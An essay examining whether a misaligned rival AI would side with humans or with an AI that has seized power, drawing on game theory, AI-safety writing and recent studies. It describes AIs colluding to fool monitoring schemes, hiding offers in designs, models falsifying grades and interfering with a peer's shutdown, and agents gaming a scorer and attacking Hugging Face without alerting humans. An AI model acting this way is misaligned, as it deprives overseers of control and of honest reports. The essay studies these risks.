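By Walt's measures, humans might seem more threatening to the rival than the incumbent does. The incumbent is far more powerful than the humans, but it may be thousands of miles away. The rival runs in a building full of people who can cut off its electricity, and who may intend to retrain or delete it once the war is over. Their power to shut it off helps them control the rival, but also gives it a reason to get away from them. Humans could make themselves less threatening by promising to leave it running,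 but only if it had reason to believe them.

Walt thought that states bandwagon (side with the state that threatens them) less often than they balance (ally against it), but that bandwagoning is more likely among weak states and states with no useful allies. Humans with a strength of 0.5 would not be a useful ally for a rival AI. Italy waited nine months before joining Germany's war in June 1940, when France was close to collapse and a share of the spoils was apparently on offer.

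Two rival AIs could destroy humans through an alliance that neither expected to last. In August 1939 Hitler and Stalin, who had denounced each other for years, secretly agreed to divide Poland. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later, but Poland had fallen within about five weeks of the first German attack.

### Mixed sides

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economic effects of AI, disagrees with the assumption made so far that humans would choose their allies as a single party. He expects AIs to quarrel among themselves as people do, with humans on every side. One AI and the countries that work with it might fight another AI and its human allies, and it would make little sense to describe such a war as humans against AIs. Barnett also doubts that conflicting goals are the main cause of war. People and companies with very different aims mostly live peacefully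 under the same laws, and wars break out when the institutions that keep the peace fail.

If he is right, humans have less reason to worry that the AIs will all side against them. But a divided humanity is a weaker partner. If humanity's strength of 2 is split evenly between the two AIs, the incumbent's side has 6 and the rival's has 5, so the rival loses a war it would have won with all humans behind it. To divide humanity, the incumbent only has to offer a few governments a better deal than their neighbours are getting, and governments have often accepted such deals.

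Barnett's opponent in one online exchange agreed that rogue AIs would probably look for human allies. But he thought the AIs working for the opposing governments might be misaligned too, and might not care much which side won. In that case, counting the humans and AIs on each side wouldn't show who was really working for whom.

A more basic objection is that AIs that care nothing for humans could all gain by wiping them out and dividing what they own. In the worked example, if the two AIs could seize all of the humans' strength and share it in proportion to their own, the incumbent would rise from 5 to about 6.1 and the rival from 4 to about 4.9. The ratio between them would still be 5 to 4, so neither would fall behind. Capable and selfish AIs would presumably find a way to agree on this. The comparison with ruthless companies doesn't offer much reassurance either, because the people who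 run them still need air to breathe, and AIs don't.

This objection is strong if neither AI relies on human allies, but weaker if one of them does. A rival with all humans behind it commands 6 against the incumbent's 5. If it agreed to divide the humans with the incumbent, it would give up that winning position and have 4.9 against 6.1. The AIs also couldn't divide everything that humans contribute, because some of it, such as an electrician's repairs, requires living people. An AI would gain most by turning on its human allies once robots could do their work, so humans would be safest if robots took a long time to reach that point.

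### When the common enemy weakens

A coalition formed for gain lasts only while the partners need each other against a common enemy. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union until Germany surrendered in May 1945, and little more than three years later the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. Humans who joined a selfish rival AI could expect it to turn on them too, possibly before the incumbent AI surrendered.

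In the earlier case, the incumbent has a strength of 5, the rival 4 and humans 2. If humans and the rival fight the incumbent together, lose nothing themselves, and divide what they capture in proportion to their starting strength, the rival gets two-thirds. Once they have captured 2.25, the incumbent is down to 2.75, humans are up to 2.75 and the rival is up to 5.5, exactly as strong as the other two combined. Any further gain makes the rival stronger than the other two together, and it no longer needs humans.

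At that point the incumbent, the AI that had taken over the world, still has more than half of its original strength, and humans are better off than when they started. They would probably feel that the war was going well. But to be able to change sides, they would have to stop helping the rival before then, while the incumbent was still dangerous.

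## Which agreements the rival could rely on

A rival that trades its help for chips has to judge whether the other side will keep its promise. Suppose the incumbent offers the rival a third of the world's chips and humans offer it half. If the rival thinks the incumbent is 90% likely to keep its word and humans are 50% likely to keep theirs, the incumbent's offer is worth an expected 30% of the chips and the human offer 25%.

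No court could enforce either deal, but some writers on AI risk think two AIs could make binding commitments to each other by methods humans couldn't use.

### Reading each other's code

Suppose the incumbent and the rival agree on a truce, and each has one chance to break it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If one attacks while the other keeps the truce, the attacker gets 5 and the victim 0. If both attack, each gets 1. The rival does better by attacking, whether the incumbent keeps the truce (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the incumbent, so both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, meaning there is no later round in which to punish an attack.

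Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how players can keep the truce if they send computer programs to act for them and each program can read the other's code. Each player can submit a program that keeps the truce if the two programs' code is identical and attacks if it differs. When both players submit this program, each gets 3. If the rival submits anything else, the incumbent's program attacks and the rival gets 1 at most. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

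He also proved that programs like this can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. So a truce that gave the incumbent most of the chips would be as reliable as an equal split, provided the rival still did better than it could in a war.

Keeping the peace by checking that two programs are identical is fragile, because one extra space in either program would start a war. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. The simplest one searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that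 if you can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", you can prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so X would be true. This can be proved from the programs' code, so by the theorem X is provable, and both programs cooperate.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it simply cooperates. Otherwise it runs the other program to see whether that program would cooperate with it, and does the same. Two of these programs would simulate each other forever if not for the 5% chance, which ends the chain of simulations after an average of 20 steps. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it.

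All these schemes require each side to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. A general who shows the enemy his signed order to stand down could also have signed a second order cancelling it. An AI with copies in a hundred data centres would have to prove that every copy was bound by the deal and would stay bound.

Humans can't make agreements that depend on each side reading the other's source code, because they have no source code to show and can't work out what a powerful AI's code will do. They could give the rival a simpler program to read, such as one for a timer that unlocks more chips for the rival every week. But someone could still unplug the timer, and humans would be no closer to understanding the rival.

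It isn't clear that AIs could take part either. The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, while a modern AI is a neural network with billions of weights, and nobody can yet prove how such a network would behave in a war. One AI could run a copy of the other and watch what it does, as Oesterheld's program does, but the copy might notice that it was being tested. The rival would also take a serious risk by handing over a working copy of itself, because the incumbent could search it for weaknesses. Two forks of the same AI could at least check that their files matched.

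In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that AIs might overcome this difficulty by redesigning themselves so that other AIs can see that they are trustworthy. They suggest the effort would be worthwhile because guaranteed trust makes so many deals possible. Even with that incentive, a rival that humans had rushed into service might not have the skill or the time to rebuild its own mind during a war.

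### Building a successor together

Two AIs that couldn't verify each other might still be able to verify a third AI that they built together. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post by Thane Ruthenis, describes two AIs designing a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own, then handing it everything they have. If the incumbent had a strength of 5 and the rival 4, the weights might be 5/9 for the incumbent's goals and 4/9 for the rival's. Neither could break the agreement afterwards, because neither would have anything left to fight with.

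This works only if each AI can specify its goals precisely enough to build them into a new mind. That is the alignment problem, which humans have just failed to solve. Ruthenis expects superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) to solve it, since it is presumably solvable and they would be better at it. But a rival much weaker than the incumbent may be unable to tell whether the shared successor serves both of them. Ruthenis concedes that either AI might try to sabotage the design in its own favour, and hopes they could manage the problem as countries manage treaties, or with a cryptographic check that the successor passes only if it has the promised goals.

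Humans would be in a worse position than the weaker AI. They can't write down their values in a form that a machine could adopt, and they couldn't check whether a proposed design contained those values. Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that humans could tell an honest proposal from a swindle. One of the AIs could teach them how, but it would then have to share the gains with them.

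### Reasoning alike

The third method needs no contact between the AIs. If you played the truce game against an exact copy of yourself in an identical room, your copy would make the same choice as you. You would get 3 points each if you both kept the truce and 1 point each if you both attacked, so you should keep the truce. Philosophers dispute this conclusion. Causal decision theory recommends attacking, because your choice can't cause your copy to do anything. Yudkowsky and others favour theories in which you choose as though you were setting the output of a procedure that you and your copy share.

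On that view the copy needn't be exact. If there is a probability q that the other player will make the same choice as you, keeping the truce gives you an average of 3q points, and attacking gives you q + 5(1 − q). Keeping the truce is better when

3q > q + 5(1 − q), which means q > 5/7.

Each AI would therefore have to be at least 71% sure that the other would choose as it did.

Ruthenis argues that superintelligences could be surer than that. For any goal and situation there is a best action, so as AIs become better at finding it, their reasoning should become more alike. He compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they would invent the same alibi if the police questioned them separately. A third suspect whom they barely know would tell a different story and look like the liar, though nobody meant to betray him. Humans are in the third suspect's position because they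 can't predict what a superintelligence will decide, and it can't count on their decisions matching its own.

This is the most speculative of the three methods. Two AIs might predict the world equally well and still disagree about when to keep a truce. Even if they reasoned the same way, the incumbent could decide to attack because it was winning, while the rival decided to make peace because it was losing. The method would work best between forks, which begin with the same weights. Two forks that each cared only about themselves would be unusually well placed to cooperate, even though they wanted different things.

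### A coalition without humans

Yudkowsky combined these ideas in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argues in point 34 that humans can't join coordination schemes between superintelligences, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He would expect twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

Point 35 concerns plans to play AIs off against each other. Suppose humans ask one AI to design microscopic machines and a second AI to check the design for hidden dangers. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, and a checker that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve.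 Alternatively, the designer can hide code in its plans for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. A sufficiently capable checker would recognise the offer, but the humans reading the same plans would miss it.

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such plans to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, which works until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to try hardest to collude when humans are close to building an aligned superintelligence, because after that misaligned AIs would never get another chance at power.

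Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that cheated humans would get a bad name among other AIs, since nobody thinks a farmer is dishonest for taking eggs from his hens. The rival could cheat humans and still be a trustworthy partner for the incumbent.

This argument is most convincing for AIs that are all far more capable than humans and have had time to study each other. The rival might not meet either condition. If it is only a little more capable than the people who built it, it has almost as much reason as they do to fear a contract that only the incumbent fully understands.

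### Who talks to whom

Ruthenis thinks AIs will probably use these exotic methods but could combine against humans without them. The strong communicate faster and more richly with each other than with the weak, so they get through more rounds of negotiation and can defend their interests in each one. He points to oligarchs who hate each other but jointly exploit a country. The tribesman in his colonial story fails because the two nations' envoys bargain with each other many times before he returns for an answer.

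A rival AI might exchange a million messages with the incumbent in the time a human committee took to draft one. But humans would build the rival and initially control its network connections, so they could try to keep the two apart. One commenter under Ruthenis's post proposed running an AI as a series of short jobs, with messages in a rigid format and no memory from one job to the next. That would make it much harder for the two AIs to conspire. It would also make the rival bad at directing a war, and human promises couldn't influence it once it had forgotten them.

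Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, made two objections to Ruthenis in the same discussion. The first was that Ruthenis had the history wrong, because colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other and cooperated very little, while indigenous peoples took sides. Ruthenis asked how often taking sides left them better off. Cannell replied that he hadn't claimed it did, but that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and that their choice of allies probably mattered. Still, the United States expelled most of the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s, when no European power was competing for their help.

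Cannell's second objection was that AIs would differ in how much they cared about humans. The partially aligned ones would form a coalition around human interests, the one thing they had in common, and the misaligned ones would form an opposing coalition out of necessity. He compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. His argument is encouraging for a world with many AIs, but with only one rival, no such coalition can form, and the outcome depends on whether that rival is partially aligned. If it is, humans can offer it less than the incumbent does and still win it over.

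Two more objections, from a commenter in a separate discussion, apply to AI coalitions in general. He saw no reason for AIs with different owners to be transparent to each other when each owner would be inspecting its own AI closely. He also argued that most tools for building trust between AIs would also help humans oversee them. For example, if the rival learned to read the incumbent's mind, its makers might use the same technique on the rival. But they would have to learn about the technique first, and the incumbent no longer has an owner to restrain it.

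Barnett, who expects wars with humans and AIs on both sides, argues that coordination will improve gradually and won't automatically become perfect once AIs are smarter than people. He expects humans to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at it than they are. In the rival problem humans lost control without choosing to, but if coordination still improves gradually, an early incumbent and a hurriedly built rival might be no better at making treaties than two governments are.

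### Two treaties in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, includes a deal between AIs in each of its two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligent AI that is secretly misaligned. With war approaching, the two AIs negotiate a peace in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Humans celebrate the treaty, though they can't check what the AIs agreed to. The governments believe Consensus-1 will keep the peace and serve humanity, but it serves the goals of the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

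In the "slowdown" ending, the leading American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best model is misaligned, shuts it down and builds a safer one. China's AI, which is still misaligned, makes a secret deal with the American AI to betray the Chinese government in return for resources in distant space. The two countries also agree to replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only AIs that comply with the treaty. They upgrade their data centres at the same pace, so neither side is ever much more exposed than the other, and by the end neither can cheat.

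A misaligned AI makes a deal in both endings, against humans in the first and to the benefit of some of them in the second. Only in the second ending does a superintelligence negotiate on the human side. Humans in the rival problem have no such negotiator, because the rival is the AI they are trying to win over.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded that stronger defences could prevent this kind of takeover, as long as no single AI controlled all the world's police and soldiers. In the discussion that followed, one commenter worried that even independently developed AIs might all be misaligned and agree to overthrow humanity and share the spoils. Another asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some human group. Any AI that went to the humans could expose all the others.

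The first commenter's reasons were that the AIs would probably find a way to communicate, that humans probably wouldn't make a believable offer of a large share of future resources, and that once AIs were capable enough, humans couldn't judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. The second commenter replied that AIs can talk to humans at least as easily as to each other, and that humans have legal institutions to back their promises. An AI plotting a coup, by contrast, is showing its partners that it lies and breaks rules, and revolutionaries often turn on each other for that reason. The commenter added that a few people might be enough to make the offer if the AI would accept a modest payment.

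The first commenter said the AIs would arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on each other's promises. He also put the chance that humans would make a generous offer below 50%, even if it would save humanity. The second commenter accepted that superintelligent AIs would learn to make useful deals, whereas humans might not. By the end, the two disagreed more about whether humans would bargain competently than about whether humans could bargain at all.

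A rival faces fewer potential informers if there is only one other AI. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario in the same series, gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind it. Each extra AI could join a plot or tell humans about it.

### Payment after victory

Humans could promise to reward the rival once the incumbent is defeated. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* sets out such a proposal and a formula for when an AI would accept. If the AI doesn't otherwise care who wins, it should help humans when

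(human payment × chance that humans win with its help) > (other AI's payment × chance that humans lose without its help).

Suppose humans alone have a 10% chance of beating the incumbent, and a 60% chance with the rival's help. If humans offer the rival half the world's chips, a 60% chance of getting them is worth 30% of the chips. If the incumbent offers a third, a 90% chance of getting them is also worth 30%, so the rival should choose whichever side it trusts more. Humans could raise their offer to anything less than five-sixths and still do better than they would alone, because a 60% chance of keeping one-sixth is worth as much to them as a 10% chance of keeping everything.

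The full formula also includes how much the AI would value the other AI's victory in itself. The proposal therefore recommends training successive AIs to start with different goals, so that if one is misaligned with humans, it is also misaligned with the next. This is another reason to build the rival from a model unrelated to the incumbent.

The proposal includes several ways to make the human promise more believable. People can publish it where AIs will read it, set money aside, and immediately start rewarding AIs that admit to being misaligned. After victory, a rich and technically advanced humanity could check which AIs had really helped and easily afford to pay them. But according to the proposal, the humans who had won might not want to spend resources on paperclips, or a different group of humans might be in charge by then.

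The proposal is most optimistic about AIs of roughly human ability that can't seize power themselves and are choosing between humans and some unknown future AI. Such an AI can talk to humans and see whether they keep their promises, but it knows nothing about the future AI that might reward it instead. The proposal is less optimistic about an AI more capable than humans that could take over with the help of another existing AI. A rival facing an incumbent AI is closer to this second case, unless humans can keep the two from talking.

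A record of kept promises would give the rival more reason to rely on an agreement with humans, but humans would have to start building that record years before they needed it. If developers had routinely lied to their AIs in tests, or deleted the ones that confessed, the rival could probably learn this from its training data and would have less reason to trust them.

### Property and contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, look for promises that don't depend on gratitude. They model humans and a misaligned AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if both stay peaceful and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

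Humans might try to reassure the AI by giving it a legal right not to be deleted. In one version of the model, an AI with that right gets 1,500 when humans exploit it, which is more than it would get from war, and humans get 3,500. But humans would get 5,000 without the right, so the AI has good reason to suspect they will eventually abolish it. The more generous the right, the more humans would gain by abolishing it. The rival would have the same reason to doubt a promise not to switch it off after the war.

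A court could not enforce a treaty in which both sides promised not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits. Humans might then sell an AI computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment, for instance. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce and would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future trades.

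Whether the AI gains more from peace or from attacking depends on how long it expects trade to last. Suppose an attack would bring it 5,000 once, and trade brings it 100 a month. If there is a 1% chance each month that trade will end, the AI can expect about 100 months of trade, worth 10,000, so it gains more by keeping the peace. If the chance is 4%, it can expect only about 25 months, worth 2,500, so it gains more by attacking.

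In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Daniel Filan asked whether reputation could make agreements reliable without courts. He said his own informal arrangements with people were about 80% reliable. Salib answered that reputation works best in close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that a complex economy needs law. Humans and a rival fighting the same war would deal with each other every day, so reputation might help somewhat. Law would help less, because human courts could protect the rival only in places that the incumbent hadn't conquered.

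Salib and Goldstein think trade could keep the peace even with an AI that is better than humans at everything, because the AI would still save time by leaving its less valuable jobs to humans. But they accept that an AI would have no reason to trade if it could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from their work.

### If the rival outgrows humans

A rival that expected to become stronger than humans and the incumbent combined would need human promises only until it did. While humans could still switch it off, it would care a great deal whether they intended to. Once it was stronger, it could take whatever they had promised it. A promised reward after victory would therefore appeal most to a rival that expected to remain weaker than humans, and such a rival would be the least useful against the incumbent.

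A rival that wasn't sure of outgrowing humans would still want a promise from them as insurance. If it thought it had a 70% chance of outgrowing them, the promise would matter in the other 30% of cases. It might also prefer to side with humans because they were weak. Helping the incumbent win would leave it dependent on the incumbent's goodwill for as long as the incumbent stayed stronger, while it wouldn't have to trust anybody if it helped humans and then outgrew them.

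Humans would then have to trust the rival. They couldn't read its intentions in its code, and good behaviour while it still needed them would be weak evidence of how it would act later. A kept promise would be evidence that they could trust it only if the rival could have gained by breaking it. Humans could test it by staging such opportunities, but it might recognise the tests.

Some rivals would keep their word. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* describes a hypothetical AI that a trillion dollars would satisfy completely. Such an AI could give humans the rest of the world without losing anything it wanted. But a rival with unlimited wants would claim to be just as easily satisfied, and humans would have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

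Humans would do better to ask for things that the rival couldn't take back. It could teach engineers to run the power grid by hand, show them how the incumbent's attacks worked, and give them the recipe for a vaccine against the incumbent's likely weapons. Humans could give the rival a small batch of chips after each lesson, as the two countries in *AI 2027* replace their chips at the same pace. If the rival broke off the exchange, it would keep the chips it had already received, and the engineers would still know how to run the grid.

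## What present AI systems do when other AIs are involved

Arguments about whether two AIs would combine against humans mostly concern machines that don't exist yet. But today's models already deal with both people and other AIs, and researchers have begun to test whether the models favor one over the other.

How an AI system behaves toward another AI may depend on how closely the two are related. Two copies of one model are like an incumbent and its fork. Different models from one company share engineers, much of their training data and sometimes a base model. Only models from different companies resemble an incumbent and an independent rival, though they too were trained on much of the same internet data.

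### A taste for machine-written text

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, judge offers by reading them, so humans start at a disadvantage if models prefer each other's writing.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI-AI Bias* with a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. They gave a model two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which it would recommend to a client. *PNAS* published a larger version in 2025, with 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. Five models each described every item and then chose between the machine-written and human descriptions.

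Every model picked the machine-written product descriptions more often than human judges did. When GPT-4 wrote the description, the models picked it 77% to 95% of the time, and people picked it 36% of the time. In the 2024 version, the human judges also preferred GPT-4's scientific abstracts, choosing them 60% of the time, so models that preferred those abstracts may have been showing good judgement rather than bias.

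If the preference came from something like loyalty, a model should like its own writing best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in 21,828 choices from the *PNAS* experiment. After adjusting for how attractively each model writes and how much each choosing model favors machine-written text in general, Żatuchin found that models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The analysis would have had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point advantage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from one company, picked each other's text slightly less often than expected, though a single pair is weak evidence. The models seem to like the same style, whichever company's model wrote the text.

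An older experiment by Tan and colleagues found that models favoured their own text, by about 15 points in Żatuchin's reanalysis. But the models were answering questions using two passages, one from a search and one written by a model. A model's own passage repeats the answer the model would already give, so the model may have favoured the passage because it matched that answer.

A rival with this preference might choose the incumbent's offer over a human offer on the same terms. Humans could probably remove most of the disadvantage by having a language model write their offer. A rival would also have a great deal to gain from choosing the right ally, while the models in these experiments had no stake in either product.

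### Games between models

Unlike a model choosing between advertisements, a model playing a prisoner's dilemma, such as the truce game between the incumbent and the rival, can lose points by trusting the wrong partner. Researchers usually have the players meet for several rounds, so that each can punish the other for an earlier attack. With the payoffs used before, two players who keep the truce for ten rounds get 30 points each, and two who always attack get 10 each. But if both know that round ten is the last, neither can punish an attack in it, so a purely selfish player will attack. Its opponent can predict this and has no reason to keep the truce in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

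*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a tournament in which 25 models from seven companies played each other and a set of fixed strategies. One of the games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that used neutral letters in place of the words "cooperate" and "defect". The most cooperative model cooperated 71.5% of the time and the least cooperative 1.5%. Anthropic's models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Some models cooperated to the end, some exploited their opponents, and some defected whatever the opponent did.

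These players came from different companies, so this is the closest of the game experiments to a meeting between an incumbent and an independent rival. Being AIs was not enough to make the models cooperate with each other. That is mildly encouraging for humans, but a rival that defected 98% of the time would be a terrible partner for them too. Humans would want a rival that cooperated with them and not with the incumbent, and a tournament without human players can't show whether any model does that. The tournament does suggest that a company's training strongly affects how its models treat partners. Humans who revived an old model could first check its record in such games, although how it plays for points is a poor guide to what it would do when control of a power station was at stake.

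Other experiments have found models more trusting than people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models, all weak by current standards, play games of 100 rounds. When opponents kept changing, several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in an earlier experiment. A rival this trusting might be easy for humans to recruit, but it would be just as easy for the incumbent to fool.

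*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes games in which models played against copies of themselves and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. The models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative opponents. They won more slowly against opponents that adapted to them, which suggests they may have habits that an opponent could exploit.

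### Protecting another model from shutdown

Saving another AI from deletion is closer to loyalty than merely liking its prose. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues reported that models will do this unasked, a behaviour they called peer-preservation. They tested eight leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. A typical task was to grade another AI's work when an honest grade would be low enough to get that AI shut down. The model also had a record of how well the two had worked together. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting the other AI.

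All eight models tested sometimes protected another AI by dishonest means, such as giving it a better grade than it deserved, interfering with its shutdown or saving a copy of it. They did this even for an AI that had been a bad colleague, and more often for a good one, in up to 99% of cases. The models also did more to protect themselves when another AI was present.

Potter and colleagues don't claim to know why the models do this, but Fortune (2026) reported that they had suggested several explanations. The models might be imitating the way people protect those they care about, they might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or there might be "something resembling AI solidarity". The explanation matters to humans choosing a rival, because a rival that disliked harming anyone might protect them too, whereas one that felt solidarity with other AIs would already be inclined to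 side with the incumbent.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the same models, includes an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. The replicators kept the task and the work history the same but replaced the AI colleague with a human employee, who would lose their job if the grade was too low. Across the four models tested, the rate of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between grading the human and grading the AI. A separate check of the models' reports found that they treated the employee as a person in at least 99.8% of runs, so they were not mistaking the human for an AI.

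This is evidence against AI solidarity. But the replicators report 50 runs for each combination of model, task and colleague, and at rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 20 points between two groups of that size. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate preference for AIs or for humans. The stakes also differed, since a person who loses a job can look for another one.

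The original result has also drawn criticism. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports objections that the set-up may have steered the models and that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation. Potter replied that the study hadn't claimed the models had any genuine motivation. A reader of the replication complained that the numbers were very hard to interpret without the transcripts. The replicators confirmed the direction of the effect in most tasks but not its size. Their rates for Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 points, and Potter's team couldn't reproduce its own figures when it ran that model again.

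Kimi K2.5, at least, doesn't seem to have misbehaved out of confusion. In 99% of the cases where it misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, which humans would find much easier to deal with than a secret rescue.

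If models protect whoever has worked well with them, humans have an advantage over the incumbent, because a new rival would spend its first days working with humans and might never have met the incumbent. The replication did not test whether models also care who made the other AI, so it can't distinguish loyalty to a copy from loyalty to a stranger. The models also had no rewards to weigh, and inflating a colleague's grade is a much smaller favour than giving up half the world's chips.

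### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest real case of AIs helping each other without permission happened in July 2026. OpenAI was using a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some discovered they could leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

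OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the incident, two from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the attackers were copies of a single unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The investigators couldn't completely rule out a few others. The incident therefore shows how copies of one model treat each other and, to a small extent, how two models from the same company do. It is not an example of an independent rival joining an incumbent.

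Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents were not trying to take over anything. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for a way to cheat. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check their methods and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

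The investigators had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one motive. The AI labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The investigators didn't check the labels in detail.

The agents' behaviour was less selfish than those labels suggest. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no agent trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might teach the group something. One agent with most of its working budget left hesitated to sacrifice its run. The others urged it on, and it agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", in which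 case it had little to lose.

They also coordinated well, considering they had met only a few days earlier. One agent directed hundreds of others and divided up the work. When agents began to worry about impostors, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. Coordination sometimes failed. For example, one agent asked for objections to a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too terse, possibly because the senders were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. This modestly supports the idea that forks could cooperate by reasoning alike, without inspecting each other's code.

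Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued but held back from an action that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and complied when a fourth vetoed this as manipulation. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

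No agent alerted a human. The investigators' search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, some saw no easy way to do it, and some took their concerns to the other agents instead. This makes it less likely that one AI in a conspiracy will inform on the rest. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been below one in a thousand. But copies of one model are not independent, and if one sees no reason to call a human, the others probably won't either. Humans therefore need different kinds of AIs more than they need a large number of them.

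The agents also had very little reason to report a plot, since humans had offered them no reward for doing so and, as far as they could see, no place to do it. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain much of their readiness to help. They may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Their attempts to falsify their own records seem to have been aimed at the scorer, and they rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

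The investigators faced a version of the rival problem themselves. They had too many transcripts to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Humans who asked a rival AI to monitor the incumbent would have the same doubt with much more at stake.

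### What a direct test would look like

A more informative test would have a person and an AI from another company compete for a model's help. Potter and colleagues have taken a step in that direction by adding a forced choice between an AI peer and a human partner to their work. A fuller test would also include competing offers and something for the model to gain.

Suppose a person and an AI are competing for 100 hours of computing time. A second AI, the chooser, decides who wins, and each competitor promises it a share of the hours. If the chooser sides with each equally often when both promise 50, it has no preference. If the person has to promise 60 to match the AI's 50, the chooser values an hour promised by the person at about 83% of an hour promised by the AI. This might be because it doubts that the person will keep the promise, or because it would rather see the AI win. Researchers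 could test which by giving the chooser its share in advance and seeing whether the difference disappears.

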